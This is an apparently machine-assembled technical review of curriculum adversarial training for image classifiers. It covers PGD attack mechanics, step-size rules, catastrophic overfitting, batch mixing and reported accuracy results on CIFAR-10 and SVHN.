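# Curriculum adversarial training: raising the number of PGD iterations during training

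## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to fool the classifier in its current state, and the classifier learns to label the altered copy correctly. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, called adversarial training the most effective defence in practice. However, it causes the classifier to make more mistakes on unaltered images, and it makes training take several times longer.

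In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) proposed a variant of adversarial training, known as CAT, that starts with unaltered images and strengthens the attack each time the classifier stops improving. In their survey, Bai and colleagues credited curriculum methods with improving accuracy on unaltered images while preserving robustness, and with reducing overfitting to the attack.

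### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Research on CAT and its successors mostly measures distance by the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input values on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8.

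*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a way to find such an image with little computation. For each input value, the gradient of the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. FGSM changes every value by the full ε in that direction, in a single step. One network in the 2014 experiments mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

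Early defences trained on FGSM examples, and attacks that took several smaller steps defeated them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from the guarantee they wanted and wrote training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ the perturbation, L the loss and E the average over the data. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation (the outer minimum). If the whole expression came close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the network, whatever algorithm produced it.

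Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the altered image x′. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every input value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original. PGD(k) is the attack that runs this update k times. To check that it finds near-worst cases, the team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so the team conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies on gradients.

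Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the training procedure as a short algorithm. For each batch of images, one training step runs as follows:

1. Set the perturbation of each image to zero, or to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and apply the PGD update k times.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images.
4. Change the weights so as to reduce that loss, then move to the next batch.

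The last step treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

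For CIFAR-10 they used PGD(7) with steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps of 2 could move a pixel value by 14 in one direction, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. They used the same settings for every epoch (pass through the training data). This is fixed-strength adversarial training, the baseline that any curriculum has to improve on.

### Why clean and robust accuracy conflict

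Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, which is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. With ordinary training, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fixed-strength adversarial training, they reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD(20). The same model's robust accuracy was higher under weaker attacks, at 50.0% under PGD(7) and 56.1% under FGSM.

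Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, despite many improvements to the method. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average, close to the 7.9-point gap in the 2017 experiment. The most robust of the 98 models in that category has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. Both figures are far above those of 2017, but its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

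Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used an artificial dataset to show how the conflict can arise. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other d features are weak, each consisting of random noise with standard deviation 1, centred on a small number η times the label. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the standard deviation to 1/√d. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average is centred three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that predicts the label from the average's sign is right more than 99% of the time.

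An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06 in this example, can shift the mean of every weak feature to the wrong side, which drops the averaging classifier's accuracy below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack, since 0.06 is far too small a shift to turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy on this dataset. A clean accuracy of at least 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and at 96% the limit is 76%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. To be 99% accurate overall, a classifier must get at least four fifths of those cases right, which means overruling the strong feature when the weak ones disagree with it. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, making the classifier overrule a strong feature that was correct.

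Photographs may contain features that help to predict the label but that small perturbations easily disturb. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists such features among the accepted explanations of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training teaches a network to do without them. Its effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of data. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and the loss increased with ε.

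*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that this loss of accuracy is inevitable for images. It argues that images of different classes in benchmark datasets are well separated, and that pairs close enough to confuse are too rare to appear in the test sets. If so, a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist, and the lost accuracy is due to current training methods. This is partly compatible with the position of Tsipras and colleagues, who allowed that such a classifier might exist even though networks in practice still rely on fragile features. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still ranks the trade-off among the most important flaws of adversarial training, while noting the theoretical doubts. The disagreement matters for a curriculum because changing the order of training can recover accuracy that the training procedure wastes, but cannot overcome a limit set by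 the data.

### Easy tasks before hard ones

Curriculum learning means training a model on easy material before hard material. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) likened it to continuation methods in optimization, which first minimize a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually restore the detail. Minimizing the smoothed version roughly locates a good minimum, and the later stages refine the position. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples similarly guide a neural network's weights towards a better solution than it would reach by starting on the full task.

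In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The curriculum began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes at a set epoch. Across 20 random initializations, test error was lowest when the easy shapes took up the first half of the 256 epochs allowed. To test whether the order of the images mattered, and not only the larger total number the curriculum provided, the researchers trained another network on both sets mixed together from the start, and it did significantly worse.

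Cai and colleagues applied the idea to attacks. They hypothesized that fixed-strength training does poorly on test data because it uses a strong attack from the first epoch, so the network always faces worst-case inputs and overfits to the attack that made them. A weak attack would take the place of the easy shapes. The analogy is loose because, in the formal definition of Bengio and colleagues, easy examples stay in the training set as harder ones are added, whereas a stronger attack replaces the easier versions of the same images unless the trainer keeps some.

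Earlier work gave some evidence that an attack can be too strong for an untrained network to learn from. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of those networks produced accurate classifiers. The small networks failed to learn at all, which is different from overfitting. Mądry and colleagues solved this by using a larger network, and their wide CIFAR-10 model learned from PGD(7) without any warm-up.

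### Two kinds of overfitting

Cai and colleagues' hypothesis treats two failures with different symptoms as one. In attack overfitting, a model resists the attacks used in training but fails against others within the same budget. Wong and colleagues produced an extreme case by training on FGSM examples that started from the unaltered image. The model had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget raised robust accuracy to 44.01%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) similarly reports robust accuracy of 0.00% after FGSM training and 50.48% after training on PGD(10).

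Mądry and colleagues had seen FGSM-trained networks fail in the same way, and explained that a single full-size step produces a very restricted set of altered images, which the network can learn to handle as a special case. The worst known attack overfitting thus comes from a weak attack, which counts against the idea that strong attacks cause it. This is also a risk for CAT, because its PGD(1) attack is the same as FGSM from the unaltered image, and the curriculum has to train on it before reaching stronger attacks.

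Robust overfitting is overfitting to the training data. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy under the same attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this pattern in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They also distinguished it from attack overfitting, which can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on test images. A model can have one without the other. For example, the networks that Rice and colleagues trained on FGSM examples avoided the collapse under PGD but still overfitted to the training images.

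A curriculum might therefore help with one failure but not the other. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports no robust overfitting against a weak adversary, meaning one with a small ε, and a great deal against a strong one. CAT keeps ε constant and varies the number of steps, so this result does not directly support starting with few steps.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

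A model can also score well because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. This happens in gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help an attack find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed signs of gradient masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks without access to the model's gradients that beat attacks with it. They found no reliance on gradient masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

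PGD can overestimate robustness in other ways too. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail to change the network's answer.

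Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models, and it lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They also observed that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, and warned against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations. CAT raises this number from one stage to the next.

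## How the number of PGD iterations sets the strength of an attack

Cai and colleagues needed attacks that ranged from harmless to strong, so they used PGD with different numbers of iterations, k. They defined an attack's strength as how close it comes to the highest loss within the perturbation budget, and argued that a larger k makes PGD stronger because it approximates that maximum more closely. This often holds, but the exceptions matter for a curriculum that uses k to measure difficulty.

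### The ε/k step rule

In the version of PGD that Cai and colleagues used, the attack starts at the unaltered image and repeats one update k times:

x′ ← Ω( x′ + (ε/k) · sign(∇L) )

The function Ω only keeps each input value within the valid range for an image. Each step is the budget ε divided by the number of iterations k, so the steps cannot add up to more than ε, and the attack needs no projection back into the budget. PGD(0) leaves the image unchanged, and PGD(1) is FGSM. In units of 1/255, a budget of 8 gives a step of 8 for PGD(1), 4 for PGD(2) and about 1.14 for PGD(7), the last attack in the CIFAR-10 curriculum. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the budget was 12 and the curriculum ended at PGD(10), with steps of 1.2.

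Raising k therefore lets the attacker recompute the gradient more often and change direction, but not move any input value further. An input value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. Under PGD(2), a value whose gradient changes sign after the first step moves up by 4 and then back down by 4.

Adversarial training more commonly uses a fixed step size and a random starting point. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used ten steps of 2 with a budget of 8. The steps total 20, enough to move a value across its whole allowed range of 16. With a fixed step size, the first increases in k let the attack change the image more. Starting from the unaltered image, one step changes a value by only 2, and the attack needs four steps to use the whole budget. A curriculum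 with a fixed step size would in effect begin with a smaller budget, whereas the ε/k rule uses the full budget from PGD(1) onwards.

The right step size depends on where the attack starts. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* compared three forms of two-step training on CIFAR-10, testing each with a 50-step PGD attack and ten restarts. Starting from the unaltered image with steps of ε/2 gave 48.43% robust accuracy. A random start with the same step size gave 45.06%, and doubling the step size to ε raised this to 48.07%. A random start can put a pixel value on the wrong side of its allowed range, leaving it further to move, which would explain why larger steps are needed.

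### A loss with one peak

To illustrate the ε/k rule, suppose an attack has a budget of 8 and changes a single input value by δ, giving a loss of −(δ − 5)². The highest loss is 0, at δ = 5. The slope is positive below 5 and negative above it, so the attack increases δ when it is below 5 and decreases it when it is above 5.

| Attack | Step size | Successive values of δ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
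| PGD(1) | 8 | 0, 8 | −9 |
| PGD(2) | 4 | 0, 4, 8 | −9 |
| PGD(4) | 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 4 | −1 |
| PGD(5) | 1.6 | 0, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4, 4.8 | −0.04 |
| PGD(7) | 1.14 | 0, 1.14, 2.29, 3.43, 4.57, 5.71, 4.57, 5.71 | −0.51 |
| PGD(8) | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

Every step has the same length, even near the peak, so the attack steps back and forth across it and finishes within one step of the peak. PGD(8) happens to land on 5, where the gradient is zero, and stays there.

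Smaller steps reduce the largest possible error, which supports Cai and colleagues' argument. But the improvement is uneven, since PGD(2) does no better than PGD(1), and PGD(7) finishes further from the peak than PGD(5).

### A loss with two peaks

More steps can also make the attack much weaker. An example is the loss δ³/3 − 5δ²/2 + 6δ, again with a budget of 8. It rises to a small peak of 4.67 at δ = 2, dips to 4.5 at δ = 3, and then climbs to 58.67 at δ = 8, its highest value within the budget.

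PGD(1) starts on an upward slope and jumps straight to 8. PGD(2) lands on 4, beyond the dip, and continues to 8. PGD(4) and PGD(8) take smaller steps, which follow the slope to the small peak at 2. The gradient there is zero, so they stay, with less than a tenth of the loss that PGD(1) reached.

Random starting points reduce this risk. An attack with ten steps of size 2 reaches the maximum from every starting point above 3. It also reaches the maximum from half of the starting points below 2, because a step can carry it over the dip. In total, it succeeds from five eighths of the allowed range. An attacker who makes three random starts and keeps the highest loss would miss the maximum about 5% of the time.

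An actual attack on an image changes thousands of values at once, and each change alters the slope for the others, so nobody can predict from k alone how close the attack will come to the maximum. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack repeatedly, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that poor local peaks are uncommon in networks trained with PGD. This may not hold for a network that has learned to mislead the attack.

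### How many steps an attack needs

The useful number of steps depends on the network and the image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. Each step was a quarter of the perturbation budget. The average loss stopped rising before the twentieth step for both an ordinary network and adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network typically failed at the first step. One of the adversarially trained networks misclassified some images after a few steps but still classified others correctly after many, so additional iterations change the outcome for only some images.

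Adding iterations sometimes makes an attack much stronger. As a baseline for their method, Cai and colleagues trained a network on SVHN with PGD(10) throughout. It reached 88% robust accuracy under PGD(10), but only 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100). Under the ε/k rule, PGD(50) also takes steps a fifth as large as those of PGD(10), so it follows a different path from the start instead of continuing the one the network had learned to resist.

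Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using PGD attacks with 10 to 2,000 steps of a fixed size. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. The accuracy of a network trained only on adversarial images levelled off as the number of steps rose, and was still 39.2% at 2,000 steps. The accuracy of a network trained on equal numbers of unaltered and adversarial images did not level off, and was 20.9% at 2,000 steps. The number of steps needed for a reliable test therefore depends on the network.

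### The number of steps used in training

A stronger attack during training does not necessarily produce a more robust network. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 10 to 40 PGD steps, keeping the step size at ε/6. They tested each classifier against PGD attacks with the same range of settings, and final robustness barely changed. Their explanation was that 12 steps of ε/6 in one direction can reach the edge of the budget from any starting point, so more steps add little.

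Wang and colleagues found that step size mattered more than the number of steps. When they fixed the number of steps at 20, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the best robustness and ε/8 gave the worst. They attributed the difference to how close each attack came to converging, which they measured with a quantity called FOSC. This complicates any comparison with CAT, because its step size shrinks as the number of steps grows.

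Gowal and colleagues also found no significant improvement from more than ten steps. They warned that training with fewer than seven steps often causes gradient masking, unless the trainer takes special care. *TAET* (2025) reports a somewhat different pattern on long-tailed data, where some classes have far fewer images than others. As training steps increased from 5 to 40, clean accuracy stayed between 73% and 79%, while robust accuracy rose to a peak at 30 steps, particularly under FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper still recommends ten steps because the further gains take much more computing time.

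The differences can be much larger below ten steps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* compares networks trained with one, two and ten steps. Its one-step and two-step attacks start at the unaltered image and take steps of ε and ε/2 respectively, so they match the PGD(1) and PGD(2) of Cai and colleagues. The ten-step attack uses steps of ε/5. The table shows robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs, with clean accuracy in brackets.

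| Dataset and budget | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% (85.16%) | 48.43% (82.15%) | 50.04% (81.88%) |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% (73.76%) | 9.92% (68.65%) | 33.24% (60.28%) |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% (91.40%) | 47.28% (92.68%) | 52.08% (91.92%) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% (88.74%) | 14.30% (92.74%) | 38.32% (84.52%) |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, a second step raises robustness from zero to 48%, and eight more steps add less than two points. At the larger budgets, even two steps give unreliable results that depend heavily on the random seed. The standard deviation was 14 points at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 13 points at 12/255 on SVHN, the budget that Cai and colleagues used for that dataset.

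One-step training can work with a random starting point, but it gives up robustness for clean accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with ten-step training on CIFAR-10. The one-step network had higher clean accuracy (86.3% against 82.6%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (41.0% against 48.2%). A curriculum has to improve on this fixed weak attack's tradeoff to be worth using.

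### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

The near-zero results for one-step training come from a sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network gains robustness at first, then loses almost all of it within an epoch, while its accuracy under the one-step attack increases. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, the collapse happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

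FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly when the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, because the loss is then linear. To measure how close the gradient was to constant, the researchers computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within its budget. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

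A one-step attack was therefore almost as strong as a many-step attack early in training, but almost useless later. How much additional iterations strengthen an attack depends on how curved the network's loss is, and training changes that curvature. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) found that training with two PGD steps also left the loss much less linear than training with 20 steps did.

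*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the collapse to the size of FGSM's single step, because the straight-slope approximation gets worse with distance, and not to the restricted variety of FGSM examples. Training on ten-step perturbations with every value pushed to the edge of the budget, as in FGSM, still gave 50.64% robust accuracy, about the same as ordinary ten-step PGD. When each run was stopped before it collapsed, reducing the FGSM step from 8 to 7 raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, about the same as using a random start. The ε/k rule gives PGD(1) the full step of 8 and no random start, which is the combination most likely to fail.

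The training loss is a poor indicator of this collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them, which stayed robust when the network itself collapsed. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness against PGD(10). Reversing the change would therefore lower the training loss very little, if at all.

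Weak attacks also fail to reveal the collapse in robustness. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under PGD(10) fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, but accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 73% to 80%, over the 100 batches in which most of the robustness disappeared.

This exposes a weakness in the lowest lessons of CAT, which evaluates a network only against attacks up to the current lesson's strength. In lesson 1, those attacks are PGD(0) and PGD(1). The network's scores against both can rise during a collapse, so CAT could keep the collapsed weights as its best result so far. It is uncertain how often this would happen, because the recorded collapses occurred in networks trained on FGSM from the beginning, whereas CAT starts lesson 1 with a network already trained on unaltered images.

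A collapse in lesson 1 does not necessarily ruin the final network. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) found that a collapsed network can regain its robustness after a few batches of PGD training. They checked accuracy under PGD every 20 batches and switched from FGSM to PGD(10) whenever it dropped sharply. With this correction, even FGSM without a random start produced a robust network, despite several collapses during training.

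CAT would respond later, at its next lesson, and with a weaker attack, PGD(2). That may be enough on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because two-step training alone was stable there. On SVHN at 12/255, two-step training often failed, so the model might not recover until a later lesson.

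## Training in lessons: the curriculum algorithm and batch mixing

CAT divides training into stages called lessons, numbered from 0 to K. In the basic version, lesson l trains the network only on PGD(l) examples, so lesson 0 is ordinary training on unaltered images and lesson 1 is FGSM training. Cai and colleagues set K to 7 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The last lesson uses as many PGD steps as the fixed-strength baseline uses throughout training.

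### The training loop

The basic curriculum adds an outer loop to fixed-strength adversarial training:

1. Start with random weights and set l to 0.
2. Train for one epoch on PGD(l) examples, generating them for each batch against the current weights.
3. On a separate validation set, measure the share of images that survive every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(l).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until this share has not risen for ten epochs.
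5. Restore the weights from the best epoch of the lesson.
6. Raise l by one and return to step 2, or stop if l has reached K.

The paper's pseudocode omits step 5, which appears only in the text. It also calls a training routine that begins by randomizing the weights. Followed literally, this would erase the network's progress every epoch, but the text makes clear that the weights carry over.

Cai and colleagues' rule moves training to the next lesson when the network's accuracy stops improving, whether at 30% or 90%. It sets no threshold, although they describe the curriculum as moving on once the network reaches a high accuracy. The rule prevents a lesson that is too hard from holding up training indefinitely, but it also moves a network to a stronger attack when it has learned little from a weaker one.

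Each move to a new lesson discards ten epochs of training, for a total of 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on SVHN. Restoring the best weights is a form of early stopping, a known remedy for robust overfitting. Some of CAT's benefit could therefore come from stopping each lesson before the model overfits, rather than from the order of the attacks.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet networks for about 150,000 steps, using only unaltered images for the first 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps before adding adversarial examples. The delay changed final clean accuracy by at most 0.2%, and longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%. These results provide no evidence that lesson 0, which uses unaltered images, is useful on its own, though they may not apply to a full curriculum because the networks trained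 on one-step attacks.

### The promotion measure

Cai and colleagues call the measure in step 3 l-accuracy. For a validation set V, it is:

l-accuracy = |{ (x, y) in V : f(A(i)(x)) = y for every i from 0 to l }| / |V|

Here A(i)(x) is the image x after PGD(i). An image counts only if the network labels all l + 1 versions of it correctly.

For example, suppose that in lesson 2 a network mislabels 5 of 100 validation images when they are unaltered, 20 after PGD(1) and 30 after PGD(2). If the 30 include all the images mislabeled in the other two cases, 2-accuracy is 70%, but if the three sets don't overlap, it is 45%. The overlap can be small because attacks with different numbers of steps follow different paths.

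For fixed weights, l-accuracy never increases as l rises, because an additional attack can only remove images from the count. Scores from different lessons are therefore not comparable, so CAT has to look for improvement within each lesson.

The basic curriculum evaluates the network against every attack used so far but trains it only on the latest. If the first epoch on PGD(l) destroys the network's resistance to weaker attacks, every set of weights in that lesson may score badly, and choosing the best of them would not solve the problem.

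### Settings from the released code

The paper gives a batch size of 200 but no learning rate or total number of epochs. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods from papers and public code. For CAT, they list 300 epochs, an initial learning rate of 0.1, reduced at epochs 150 and 250, and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 5 × 10⁻⁴. For the original method of Mądry and colleagues, they list 200 epochs and a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

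Pang and colleagues also list CAT as having no early stopping, which is hard to reconcile with the published rule for restoring the best weights. A fixed total of 300 epochs fits poorly with a curriculum whose length depends on how quickly the network stops improving.

The fixed learning-rate schedule makes the effect of individual lessons harder to judge. The learning rate drops at epoch 150, whichever lesson the network has reached by then. Lowering the learning rate often raises accuracy by itself, so a lesson could seem especially useful because the drop happened during it.

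Cai and colleagues released code with one script for training, another that runs each attack and stores the result for every image, and a third that combines these results. The results for individual images are needed because, as in the example above, the separate accuracies do not determine how many images the model classifies correctly under every attack. The researchers tested the code with Python 2.7.12 and PyTorch 0.3.1, both now very old.

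### Forgetting on SVHN

Cai and colleagues found that, under the basic curriculum, the network lost what it had learned in earlier lessons. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on SVHN. After lesson 7, its accuracy was almost 100% under both PGD(6) and PGD(7), which are PGD attacks with six and seven steps. During lesson 9, its accuracy under PGD(6) fell below 10%, and its accuracy under PGD(7) also fell sharply. They called this catastrophic forgetting, a term for a network losing an earlier skill while learning a new one.

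The scores near 100% on attacked images are as strange as the collapse. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 95.66% of unaltered SVHN test images correctly, so a higher score on attacked test images would mean that the attack made them easier to classify. Scores near 100% would be less surprising on training images, and the paper does not specify whether the forgetting experiment used test images.

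Kurakin and colleagues had found that their FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide how to change each image, and they believed the network learned to recognize the resulting pattern. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied.

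PGD in CAT is iterative, but its changes to the input also follow a regular pattern. With SVHN's budget of 12, PGD(6) takes steps of 2. Six such steps, each up or down, change an input value by 0, 4, 8 or 12 in either direction, as long as the gradient is never exactly zero and the value stays within the valid range. PGD(9) takes steps of 1.33, giving changes of about 1.3, 4, 6.7, 9.3 or 12. A network could learn to recognize the pattern of one lesson's attack and then lose that ability when the pattern changes. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

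If this explanation is right, the network never had a general resistance to attack that it could forget. The failure would then be a form of attack overfitting, similar to the collapse in one-step training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same kind of collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM, so the collapse is not specific to FGSM.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers these collapses. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* says the fundamental cause is poorly understood despite numerous studies. It proposes that the cause is rapid growth in the mixed Hessian, which describes how changes to the input affect the gradient used to update the weights.

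### Batch mixing

To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues kept the earlier attacks in use. With batch mixing, each batch in lesson l contains examples made at every strength from PGD(0) to PGD(l). The training loss becomes a weighted sum:

Σ (i = 0 to l) αᵢ · Σ L( f(A(i)(x)), y )

The inner sum covers the images assigned to PGD(i), and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Cai and colleagues found that equal weights of 1/(l + 1), with the same number of examples at each strength, worked well enough. In lesson 4, each weight is 1/5, and a batch of 200 contains:

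- 40 unaltered images
- 40 PGD(1) examples
- 40 PGD(2) examples
- 40 PGD(3) examples
- 40 PGD(4) examples

Batch mixing brings CAT closer to the formal definition of curriculum learning, which keeps easy examples in use. It also reduces the strongest attack's share of each batch as training goes on.

| Lesson | Strengths in the batch | Examples at each strength | Share made with the strongest attack |
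|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD(0) and PGD(1) | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | PGD(0) to PGD(4) | 40 | 20% |
| 7 | PGD(0) to PGD(7) | 25 | 12.5% |
| 9 | PGD(0) to PGD(9) | 20 | 10% |

In the last CIFAR-10 lesson, half of the batch consists of unaltered images and examples made with at most three PGD steps, while the fixed-strength baseline trains only on PGD(7) examples. Besides preventing forgetting, batch mixing therefore changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy, so any gain in clean accuracy is harder to attribute to the curriculum.

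Kurakin and colleagues had already mixed unaltered and adversarial images, using batches of 32 in which half the images were adversarial. They found the mixture important for training with batch normalization, a technique that rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each batch. They gave each adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of an unaltered one, so unaltered images accounted for about 77% of the total weight. In CAT, the unaltered share falls to 12.5% by lesson 7.

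They also found that training with a single value of ε made a network robust only to that value, so they recommended choosing ε at random for each image. Batch mixing similarly varies the number of steps.

Later work also mixes data to prevent forgetting. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly retrains a model on adversarial examples selected by a learned policy. Training on these examples alone can make the model worse on the original data, but adding a moderate share of the original examples improved performance substantially.

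However, unaltered images can also weaken a network's defences, as they did in the ImageNet experiments of Xie and Yuille.

### Accuracy against attacks up to K

Cai and colleagues compared fixed-strength training, the basic curriculum, and the curriculum with batch mixing on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, another standard image classifier. The table shows the share of images that each model classified correctly under every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(7) on CIFAR-10, and from PGD(0) to PGD(10) on SVHN.

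| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | SVHN, ResNet-50 | SVHN, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 45.78% | 46.67% | 19.59% | 55.98% |
| Basic curriculum | 67.48% | 63.85% | 10.72% | 8.25% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 73.36% | 73.05% | 79.02% | 65.16% |

On CIFAR-10, the basic curriculum improved on fixed-strength training by 17 to 22 percentage points, and batch mixing added another 6 to 9. On SVHN, the basic curriculum did much worse than fixed-strength training, which is consistent with the forgetting experiment. Adding batch mixing raised accuracy by 57 points for DenseNet-161 and 68 points for ResNet-50.

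The ResNet-50 baseline on SVHN is not a useful comparison, because the network had probably learned to label every image as the digit 1. Its score of 19.59% matches the share of SVHN test images that show a 1 (5,099 of 26,032). Mądry and colleagues' small networks also gave every image a single label when they failed to learn from PGD. Cai and colleagues reported that the baseline's training accuracy did not improve for a long time, found no obvious bugs, and suggested that the network might be too small. The basic curriculum's scores on SVHN are even lower.

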